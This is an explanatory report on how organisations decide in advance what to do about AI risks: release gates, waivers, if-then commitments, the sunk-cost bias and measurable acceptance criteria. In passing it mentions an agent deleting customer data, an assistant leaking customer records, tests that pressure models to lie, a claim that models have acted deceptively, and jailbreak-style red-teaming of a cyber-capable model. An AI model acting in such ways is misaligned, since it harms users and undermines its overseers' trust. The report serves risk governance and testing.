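# Predefined risk-response decisions and release gates for AI systems

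## What can an organisation do about an AI risk, and what is a release gate?

A risk response is what an organisation decides to do about a risk it has identified. The usual options are to accept, mitigate, transfer or avoid the risk. A release gate is a decision point that a product must pass before it reaches a wider group of users. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence can write down in advance what they will do if testing finds a given problem. They can also set a rule that a release stops while a severe problem remains unresolved. Engineers, drug regulators and space agencies used versions of these ideas long before anyone applied them to language models.

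Suppose a retailer uses an AI assistant on its website for customer service. The assistant can look up orders and issue refunds without staff involvement. It sometimes pays refunds it shouldn't, and occasionally reveals one customer's details, such as an address or order history, to another.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, advises its examiners that they may classify AI systems by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. OCC (2026) notes that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The retailer's assistant moves money and reads personal records, so it is nearer the riskier end of this range even if it is technically simple.

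### Likelihood, severity and what remains

A risk has two parts, how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), multiplies the two and calls the product "exposure". The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), gives project teams a simple way to do this calculation. A team scores likelihood from 1 (a chance below 5%) to 5 (above 80%). It also scores impact from 1 to 5, where a financial loss under £10,000 counts as 1 and a loss over £1 million as 5. The team then multiplies the two scores to get the risk score.

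Suppose the retailer's assistant wrongly pays 400 refunds a year, at an average of £20. The £8,000 loss is practically certain, so the score is 5 × 1 = 5. Suppose there is also a 4% chance each year of a large disclosure of customer data, which would cost the retailer £2 million. The score is again 5 (1 × 5), but the expected annual loss is £80,000 (0.04 × £2 million), ten times as much. Scores like these help a team sort a long list of risks, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether to launch. The £80,000 also leaves out the harm to customers. CDDO lists loss of privacy among the impacts that are hard to quantify, and tells teams to consult experts and the people concerned before settling on a score.

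Whether a risk is too large depends on what the organisation is prepared to bear. NIST distinguishes risk appetite, the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders will take in pursuit of their objectives, from risk tolerance, the narrower readiness to bear the risk that remains after a response. In NIST's example of an email service, the appetite might be that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the matching tolerance that no interruption in core hours should last more than five minutes, which someone can check against a log. For the retailer, "we accept some mistaken refunds in exchange for faster service" expresses an appetite, while "mistaken refunds stay below 0.5% of all refunds by value in any month" is a tolerance. When the retailer turns such a limit into a test that the assistant must pass before release, the limit becomes an acceptance criterion.

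An organisation can tolerate some kinds of risk much more than others. CDDO describes five levels of risk appetite, from "averse" to "eager", and wants the board to approve the choice. The retailer might be "open" to small financial losses but "averse" on security, which under CDDO's definition means no tolerance for data leakage.

Residual risk is the risk that remains when mitigations are in place. NIST takes its terms for this from COSO, a US group that writes guidance on corporate controls. Inherent risk is the risk an organisation would face if management did nothing. Target residual risk is the amount management is willing to keep, and actual residual risk is the amount that remains, which should not exceed the target. If the retailer installs a filter that stops nine disclosures in ten, the disclosures it misses are part of the actual residual risk. The retailer has to compare that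 risk with its tolerance, because a 90% reduction may still leave too much.

### The four responses

Each response would mean something concrete for the refund assistant, and something different for each of its two faults.

| Response | Mistaken refunds | Disclosure of other customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The finance director signs off an expected loss of £8,000 a year | An executive with the authority to do so records that the retailer will launch although disclosures may occur |
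| Mitigate | The assistant pays refunds up to £50; staff approve anything larger | The database gives the assistant only the records of the customer who has logged in |
| Transfer | The software supplier agrees by contract to repay mistaken refunds | An insurer covers part of the claims and legal costs |
| Avoid | The assistant takes refund requests, but only staff can pay them | The retailer launches the assistant without access to customer records, or does not launch it |

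Accepting a risk is a decision, so it needs a person with the authority to make it and a record that they did. A retailer that launches without noticing the disclosures has not accepted that risk, and neither has an engineer who noticed them and told nobody. NIST recommends recording these decisions in a risk register, which lists each risk's likelihood, impact, chosen response and status, and the risk owner who is accountable for it. CDDO considers acceptance appropriate when a risk is within the organisation's tolerance. Mistaken refunds easily qualify, because the retailer bears the loss itself. The disclosures would mostly harm customers, and data protection law limits how far the retailer may accept that harm.

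Mitigation can reduce either the likelihood of a harm or its severity. For example, restricting the assistant's database access makes a disclosure less likely, and hiding street addresses and payment details from the assistant makes a disclosure less severe. CDDO calls this "limitation" and describes it as a blend of acceptance and avoidance. The description is apt because mitigation nearly always leaves some risk, and someone must then decide what to do about it.

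When a risk is transferred, an insurer or supplier pays some of the retailer's costs, but this doesn't help the customer whose address a stranger has read. CDDO gives warranties and indemnities in supplier contracts as an example. It also counts making users responsible for checking the system's output as a transfer, which is a much looser sense of the word. A notice asking customers to check the assistant's answers would not give the retailer any money or help the person whose data had leaked.

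According to CDDO, avoidance suits cases where the possible impact and the cost of mitigation are both too high. It removes the risk, but usually some of the benefit too. An assistant with no access to customer records cannot disclose them, but it also cannot look up an order to decide on a refund, which is probably the feature that justified the retailer's project.

For that reason, organisations often combine responses, even for a single risk. The retailer might cap automatic refunds at £50, accept the smaller loss that remains, and have the supplier indemnify it against a software fault that pays the same refund a thousand times. For the data, it might limit access to the logged-in customer's own records, leave order histories out of the first release, and insure against part of the cost of any leak that still happens. Each decision needs its own entry in the register, because a single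 entry such as "We mitigated it" would not show a later reader who accepted the remaining risk.

### The NIST framework

The US government's general guidance on these decisions is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and sector. Its central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), groups the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" the context and possible impacts of a system, "measure" testing, and "manage" what the organisation does about the results. The manage function opens with four items that take an organisation from the question of release to a record of what remains:

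- **Manage 1.1** calls for a determination of whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. The retailer would ask whether the assistant really shortens the wait for a refund, and whether it should go live.
- **Manage 1.2** sets priorities among the documented risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. The disclosures would probably come before the mistaken refunds.
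- **Manage 1.3** covers the responses to high-priority risks, which the organisation develops, plans and documents. NIST names mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as options.
- **Manage 1.4** requires documentation of the residual risks to those who acquire the system and to end users. If a software company sold the assistant to the retailer, it would record what remained for the retailer and for the retailer's customers.

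The list places the deployment decision before the steps of choosing responses and documenting the residual risk. However, NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence, and it expects organisations to repeat the process. It also places an initial "go/no-go decision" at the end of the map function, before measurement begins. A retailer that wants its launch decision to reflect the residual risk therefore has to return to Manage 1.1 after finishing Manage 1.4. The standard for that later decision comes from Measure 2.6, under which the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance and that it can fail safely.

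The 2023 text remains in use while NIST revises the framework. The agency's main page for it, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces the revision but lists no draft. The only change NIST has specified comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those subjects appears in Manage 1.1 to 1.4, so that instruction alone would not change the four responses. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure.

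US agencies have begun to use "Super Intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, so readers looking for the framework on government sites may see the new term. The OCC traces it to an executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

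*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define risk differently. The general standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives, whereas the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000 calls a response to risk "risk treatment", which is wider than mitigation because it includes transfer and acceptance, neither of which reduces the harm itself.

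### Gates, hard gates and waivers

The wording of Manage 1.1 does not require an organisation to reach its decision before a release. A release gate adds that requirement. The retailer might set one gate before its own staff try the assistant, another before a few hundred customers do, and a third before it opens the assistant to everybody. At each gate, someone with authority must give approval before more people can use the assistant.

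At an ordinary gate, the people in charge weigh the evidence when they meet. They may learn that the assistant discloses data in rare cases and decide that the benefits justify going ahead. For a hard gate, the organisation writes a condition beforehand, and the gate blocks release by default while that condition is unmet, so the people at the meeting do not weigh the benefits against the risk. The condition might be that the retailer knows of no way to make the assistant show one customer's records to another. The people at the gate then only have to establish whether such a way exists.

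An advisory review can involve the same tests and experts as a hard gate, but the two differ when the reviewers object or have not finished. After an advisory review, the product manager reads the report and decides whether to launch. If the report is late, the launch can go ahead without it. At a hard gate that requires a completed review, the launch cannot go ahead until the report is finished. An organisation can tell which of the two it has by asking what would happen if the reviewers did nothing.

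Hard gates usually allow waivers, which are recorded permissions to pass a gate whose condition is unmet. The retailer might, for example, allow 200 customers to use the assistant for two weeks while engineers repair a known disclosure fault. Granting a waiver means accepting the risk temporarily, but an organisation can accept a risk within its tolerance without one. It needs a waiver only if it had decided beforehand that the risk should stop the release. If the retailer instead rewrites the condition from "any way to show another customer's records" to "any easy way", the assistant may pass without a recorded exception, and someone reading the records later would find nothing unusual.

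A gate's condition also determines which responses can open it. If the retailer's engineers fix the fault, they have mitigated the risk and the assistant can pass. If the retailer removes the assistant's access to customer records, it has avoided the risk and the assistant can pass in a reduced form. Buying insurance does not open this gate, because the condition concerns disclosures, not their cost. Accepting the risk without a repair requires a waiver, so the strength of a hard gate depends heavily on who may sign waivers.

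## Why decide before the test results arrive?

People have most reason to seek a waiver just before a launch, when a delay would be most disruptive. Decision-makers may then reverse an earlier decision just to avoid the delay, even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI developer is about to release an agent that works inside its customers' computer systems. Testers see signs that the agent might, in rare circumstances, delete data at many customers at once. Let *p* be the probability of this harm if the agent goes out as it is, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, and *C* the cost of delaying the release until engineers have repaired the fault. Releasing now carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Delay is cheaper when that product exceeds *C*, so the break-even probability is

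*p\** = *C* / *L*

and the developer should delay whenever *p* is higher than *p\**.

Suppose *L* is $2 billion. Six months before launch, engineers can repair the fault alongside their other work, so the delay costs only $2 million and the break-even probability is 0.1%. By launch week, the company has paid for advertising and promised customers a date, so the same delay costs $20 million and the break-even probability is 1%. If the testers estimate *p* at 0.5%, the expected loss is $10 million on both dates. With the same evidence, the company should therefore delay the release if it decides six months before launch, but go ahead if it decides in launch week.

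This assumes the company would pay the whole $2 billion. It might pay far less, because contracts can cap its liability, some customers will never sue, and it cannot pay more than it owns. If it bears a tenth of the loss, its own *L* is $200 million and its launch-week threshold rises to 10%.

| Break-even probability | Six months before launch (delay costs $2 million) | Launch week (delay costs $20 million) |
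|---|---|---|
| The company bears the whole $2 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| The company bears $200 million | 1% | 10% |

At a probability of 5%, a company in the bottom row would release in launch week because its own expected loss would be $10 million, half the cost of waiting. The expected loss to everyone would be $100 million.

The formula assumes that the repair removes the risk entirely. If a repair only halves the risk, every threshold in the table doubles. *C* includes only the company's future costs of waiting, so it excludes the money already spent on training the model. It also excludes the benefits that customers miss while they wait, which someone weighing everybody's interests would add.

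### Is the launch-week decision a mistake?

If the company bears the whole loss and its estimates are sound, releasing with a 0.5% risk in launch week is rational, because a delay would cost $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. A rule that forces the delay is worth having only if it saves money elsewhere, which it can do by changing what the team does in the preceding six months. A team that expects to launch whatever the late tests find has little reason to look for faults early. If the team knows that an unrepaired fault will stop the launch, it compares a $2 million repair now with a $20 million delay later. Each early repair of a 0.5% risk saves $8 million, and each forced delay in launch week wastes $10 million. The strict rule therefore saves money overall if it brings about more than five early repairs for every four late delays.

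The case for a rule is stronger when the company bears only a tenth of the loss. Its share of the expected loss at 0.5% is $1 million, less than the $2 million cost of the early repair, so it would not repair the fault on either date. Leaving the fault alone in launch week is still rational for the company, but it is bad for the customers. A hard gate that the company could not waive would make the early repair worthwhile, because the alternative would be a $20 million delay. But the company would gain $19 million by abandoning the gate in launch week, so the gate encourages early repair only if the engineers believe it will be enforced.

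The people deciding may also misjudge the risk. No one can measure a 0.5% chance of an event that has never happened, and an honest estimate might be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. Someone who wants to launch can settle on 0.8%, just under the launch-week threshold, without saying anything plainly false. Setting the rule in advance helps because people choose the standard before they know whose project will fail it. It helps more if the rule depends on something testers can observe, such as any deletion of customer data in a set of trial runs, than if it depends on an estimated probability.

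### Escalation of commitment

One source of such misjudgement is escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) describe and repeat Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment on it in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. Staw had 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million. The others were told that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the most money to the previously chosen division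 when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 online participants and confirmed only part of this. People who had made the first choice gave a failing division $8.4 million on average, while people who had inherited the choice gave $7.0 million. For a recovering division, the averages were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. Responsibility made people favour their own earlier choice, but failure did not strengthen this effect. Participants also gave less to failing divisions than to recovering ones, which is the reverse of Staw's result.

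*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found even less of an effect. Its 365 Polish-speaking participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, whether or not they had made the first choice themselves. However, the study left out a step from Staw's experiment, in which the students responsible for the first choice briefly justified it in writing. Writing a justification might be part of what makes people stick to a decision, and managers who sponsor a product have usually written several justifications for it.

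Reviews of many studies also support the sunk-cost effect. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 effect sizes from research published between 1976 and 2013. They found clear evidence that money already spent influences decisions, though the size of the effect depended on the type of decision. They distinguish between using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and putting more resources into an unfinished project, which is closer to a release decision. Familiarity with economic decision-making did not reliably protect people from the effect. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of more than 160 studies that also linked earlier spending to greater escalation. The paper notes, however, that most research examines a single decision, whereas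 managers often face the same failing project repeatedly.

The pattern can last for years in working organisations. Dustin Sleesman of the University of Delaware, who reviewed such research with three colleagues, mentions an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade. He says a positive outlook fuelled escalation in settings as different as government programmes and climbs of Mount Everest. In a release meeting, the same outlook could lower the estimate of *p*.

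An organisation could give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one, but the evidence for this remedy is uneven. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested advice of this kind in a real organisation and found conditional support. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists replications of Staw's experiment and classes the outcome of a 2022 study of changing who is responsible as mixed. The case for advance rules therefore should not rely heavily on Staw's result. People seem to favour their own earlier choices, though how much varies a good deal, but rising costs would change launch-week decisions even if nobody were biased.

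Language models may escalate too, depending on how people set them up. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave a version of Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When the model acted alone and was responsible for the first choice, it gave a failing division only $4.65 million of the $20 million, less than the human participants did in the 2025 replication. When two copies deliberated as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades and whose stock options depended on it. It gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. That prompt strongly encouraged escalation, and the results come from a single model that is now well behind newer ones. Still, a company that lets several AI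 agents debate a launch should not assume that the debate will correct for attachment to the project.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky makes the best-known argument for deciding in advance about advanced AI, an idea he helped the evaluation group METR develop in 2023. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) defines an if-then commitment as a developer's promise to have mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if necessary. He calls the capability threshold that triggers the commitment a tripwire.

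In his worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to give a malicious person, through its advice, a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If the developer can do neither, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

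Karnofsky sees several advantages in this form of promise:

- People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can agree on what to do if it does. Those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, and sceptics expect to pay for little beyond the tests.
- The people who design tests know what they have to find out, namely whether a model is close to the tripwire.
- A developer that expects to reach the tripwire in a certain year can work backwards and hire the people it needs to have safeguards ready by then.
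- Models without the dangerous capability escape the cost of the extra safeguards.

Developers who plan backwards from a tripwire have the same incentive to repair early as in the break-even example, but for work that takes years. They cannot put together better security for model weights in launch week, however much they spend. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers do most of their risk work before the final training run. During that time, they would set the level of risk they will tolerate, pair each capability threshold with a required strength of mitigation, and use past trends to predict which thresholds the next model will cross. The paper recommends this timing because some protections take a long time to build and because finishing the work well before deployment avoids the commercial pressure of release deadlines.

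There is some evidence that the incentive works. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reviewed its own if-then policy after two and a half years and reported that the policy had led it to build increasingly accurate filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also reported putting the associated safeguards into operation in May 2025. This is a company's assessment of its own policy, and nobody can observe what it would have built without one. But it fits Karnofsky's prediction that a known future requirement makes a company start work early.

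### Objections to deciding in advance

The people who write a rule may not foresee the risk that matters. Karnofsky accepts this, and he also doubts that if-then commitments suit harms that accumulate through many small incidents, which an organisation may handle better by monitoring and reacting. For the remaining cases, he answers that one mitigation often protects against many dangers. For example, strong security for model weights limits what a thief can do with a model, whether or not anyone foresaw the particular misuse.

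Campos and colleagues add open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a system without a fixed list of risks to look for. In their example, a developer might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only through knowledge it acquired in training, but if the model can read very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When testers find a severe new risk, Campos and colleagues want the developer to analyse it and revise the thresholds. The developer could also make that analysis a condition of a hard gate, so that the release could not go ahead until someone had examined the new risk.

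Rules also become outdated. When Anthropic wrote its policy in September 2023, language models were mostly chat programs, but by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate computers. The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

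Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies publish imperfect policies early and improve them with use, much as they develop products. This helps to replace obsolete tests, but a developer also needs a rule for results that are still unclear on the day of the decision. Karnofsky's earlier essay for the Carnegie Endowment suggests a buffer, under which safeguards become compulsory when tests show that a model is near the tripwire. Anthropic similarly applied its stricter safeguards where it could not tell whether a model had crossed the line. Some harmless models will therefore carry safeguards they don't need, and a developer can estimate that burden beforehand.

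The hardest objection to answer is that a company can rewrite a rule that binds only itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a related argument using an imagined promise from 2020 to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done so or nearly done so, and that companies should therefore pause now. The promise is hypothetical, so nobody broke it. The example could show that people grow used to warning signs, or that a rule from 2020 would have stopped development over behaviour that proved manageable.

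When a company relaxes a real commitment, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or just wants to launch. Its reasons are more believable if the change applies only to future models, and the company publishes both the change and the reasons before it has those models' test results, than if the change clears a model already waiting for release.

Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to hold back companies that see a large commercial opportunity. In the long run, he wants outside auditors and regulation, and probably international coordination. Until then, he suggests a commitment can include an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival that follows no such rules is close to building a more capable model. The clause would at least give outsiders a stated condition to check, though the developer would still judge how close its rival had come.

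## How is an acceptable level of risk written down in advance?

A condition can bind a company only if someone can tell whether the company has met it. An acceptance criterion must therefore state, before testing, how much risk may remain at release. If a developer worries that its chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, it could write the criterion in several ways, each of which captures part of the risk.

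| Form | Example | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected harm | The model adds no more than 0.1 expected deaths a year | Likelihood and severity together | Whether the harm comes as many small accidents or one catastrophe |
| Severity class | No release while a risk in the "catastrophic" class is unresolved | How bad the harm could be | How likely the harm is |
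| Capability threshold | Extra safeguards if the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen | What the model can do | Whether anyone would try, and how well the safeguards work |
| Test score | The model answers fewer than 5% of a set of forbidden questions | Behaviour on that test | Questions and attacks outside the test |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The developer adds safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth | Whether an affordable improvement remains | Whether the remaining risk is tolerable |

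### Limits on expected harm

A limit on likelihood multiplied by severity covers both parts of a risk, and a company can compare it directly with the losses from waiting, as in the break-even rule. OpenAI has published only a severity threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This definition does not specify whether OpenAI would accept a 1-in-10 chance each year of 1,000 deaths, which is 100 expected deaths a year, or a 1-in-10,000 chance, which is 0.1.

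Other developers are no more specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found none that expresses its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI reports that it now estimates both probability and severity for cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it gives no maximum for any of these risks.

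One reason is that the estimates are uncertain. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, as Stelling and colleagues point out, whereas an AI catastrophe could be the first of its kind.

Expected harm is also the same for a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as for one certain death. A company that is more averse to catastrophes can set separate limits for accidents of different sizes. It might allow a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, but only a 1-in-a-million chance of one that kills 1,000. The first limit permits 0.01 expected deaths a year and the second permits 0.001, so the limit for the larger accident is ten times stricter in expected deaths.

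### Severity classes

Companies set very different thresholds for the worst class of harm. Stelling and colleagues quote a threshold from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal duties in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet the second OpenAI threshold but not the first. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

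Severity alone is a poor condition for release, because someone can nearly always imagine a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. Some companies therefore rate likelihood as well. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rates both on a scale from low to very high. The chip maker NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to get a score, though Stelling and colleagues found no apparent link between this score and any particular scenario of harm.

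Engineers sometimes define acceptable risk by how many failures a system must withstand instead of by a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A machine's designer can check each part against this rule, but it is harder to apply to a language model because one cleverly worded prompt might defeat several safeguards that looked independent.

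### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI requires suitable security while developing such a model and safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

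| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
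| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

To decide which level a model has reached, OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance that suggest the model may have reached a level. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. For the capability tests, it uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, on the highest settings and with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could obtain. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because people may later find ways to get better results from the same model. The final decision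 is a judgement based on all the evidence, not only the scores.

A capability level does not show how much risk remains once safeguards are working, so OpenAI has a separate standard that requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High standard very vague and objects that the same words could be applied to any level of danger. OpenAI plans to choose a metric and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the framework does not list these thresholds, so outsiders cannot use them as a criterion.

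OpenAI had to apply the standard at the Critical level for the first time in 2026. In its 2025 framework, it had not yet specified any safeguards for that level and promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, described the safeguards, and judged them sufficient for release. The model was on sale two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

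The other 8.5% does not measure how often attackers would succeed, because OpenAI also monitors use and restricts access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI had decided in advance that a Critical model would need stronger safeguards, but its framework contained no published target for how strong they had to be, so nobody outside the company could compare 91.5% with one. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework and to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

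### Test scores

xAI came closer to a plain number. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it made release depend on an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to lie and compares its answers with what it otherwise states to be true. Anyone who has the test questions and access to the model can check limits like these.

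The limits are looser than they may sound. If a model answers 5% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but a determined user will change the wording after each refusal. A harmless slip and a complete recipe also count equally toward the answer rate. On MASK, a model could lie in 49 of every 100 scenarios and still pass.

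It is also unclear how much harm meeting a given score would prevent. xAI used the MASK limit for the risk of losing control of a model, but Stelling and colleagues found that the company defined no tolerance for the risk itself. They also report that the final version of xAI's framework omitted specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on how well safeguards against misuse must work. That seems too low for xAI, because its limit on the answer rate is measurable, though loose.

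### Which figure counts?

Suppose a rule requires an answer rate below 5%. Testers put 300 restricted queries to a model, and it answers 9 of them. The observed rate is 3%, so the model appears to pass. But the 300 queries are only a sample of what users could ask, and another 300 of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%. The upper end is the true rate *p* at which a result as good as this one, or better, would have only a 2.5% probability:

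P(9 or fewer answers in 300 | *p*) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.056

If the upper end of the interval has to be below 5%, the model fails. The same test can therefore support either decision, and people who see the result first can choose the reading they prefer. The rule has to state beforehand whether the observed rate or the upper end must be below 5%.

| | The observed rate counts | The upper end counts |
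|---|---|---|
| Most answers allowed in 300 queries | 14 | 7 |
| Chance that a model with a true rate of 6% passes | About 20% | Under 1% |
| Chance that a model with a true rate of 3% passes | Nearly all | About 32% |

Under the stricter reading, a model over the limit almost never passes, but with 300 queries, two out of three models well under the limit also fail. A larger test reduces this problem. If a model answers 30 of 1,000 queries, the observed rate is still 3%, but the upper end falls to about 4.3% and the model passes on either reading. The stricter rule therefore gives developers a reason to test more, whereas under the looser rule a small test gives a model over the limit a better chance of passing.

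Repeated tests cause a similar problem. When the observed rate counts, a model with a true rate of 6% has a 20% chance of passing a single test, but a 67% chance of passing at least one of five separate tests. The rule should therefore require the developer to pool all the runs or to name the run that counts before it starts. It should also fix the model version and state whether the safeguards are on, because a capability test needs them off. Even a well-written rule deals only with chance variation in the sample. If the 300 queries are much easier to refuse than the ones a real attacker would write, the test will underestimate the risk, and adding more queries of the same kind won't correct the error.

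### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires an employer to reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. The courts have read this to mean that the employer must add a safeguard unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a filter would cost an AI developer £1 million and prevent expected harm worth £400,000. In an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the developer would reject the filter. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the developer must install it, because it costs less than £1.2 million.

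Under this criterion, a developer must make any further improvement that is cheap enough, even when a model has passed every numerical limit. The criterion also becomes stricter as technology improves, since a safeguard that was impracticable in 2024 may have become routine. But it permits a very large risk if every way of reducing it is too expensive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines it with upper limits, and generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it.

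An AI developer could use the same combination, with a fixed risk limit that blocks release and a duty to keep reducing risk below that limit. The duty alone would be a weak condition for a hard gate, because people can argue for a long time over whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, and they would be doing so just before launch.

### Safety margins and the EU Code of Practice

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones, each company that signs has to write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk rather than meet a common level.

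For the main risks, the company defines measurable tiers. These must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may proceed with development, release or use only if they all are. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risk.

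The decision must include a safety margin in case the assessment is too optimistic. The Code mentions capability improvements after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that users manage to get round. If a developer has a 5% limit on forbidden answers and expects new attack methods to raise the rate by half before its next test, it should require a rate below about 3.3% on the day of release (5% ÷ 1.5). The model that answered 30 of 1,000 queries would fail this stricter limit if judged by the upper end of its estimated range, 4.3%.

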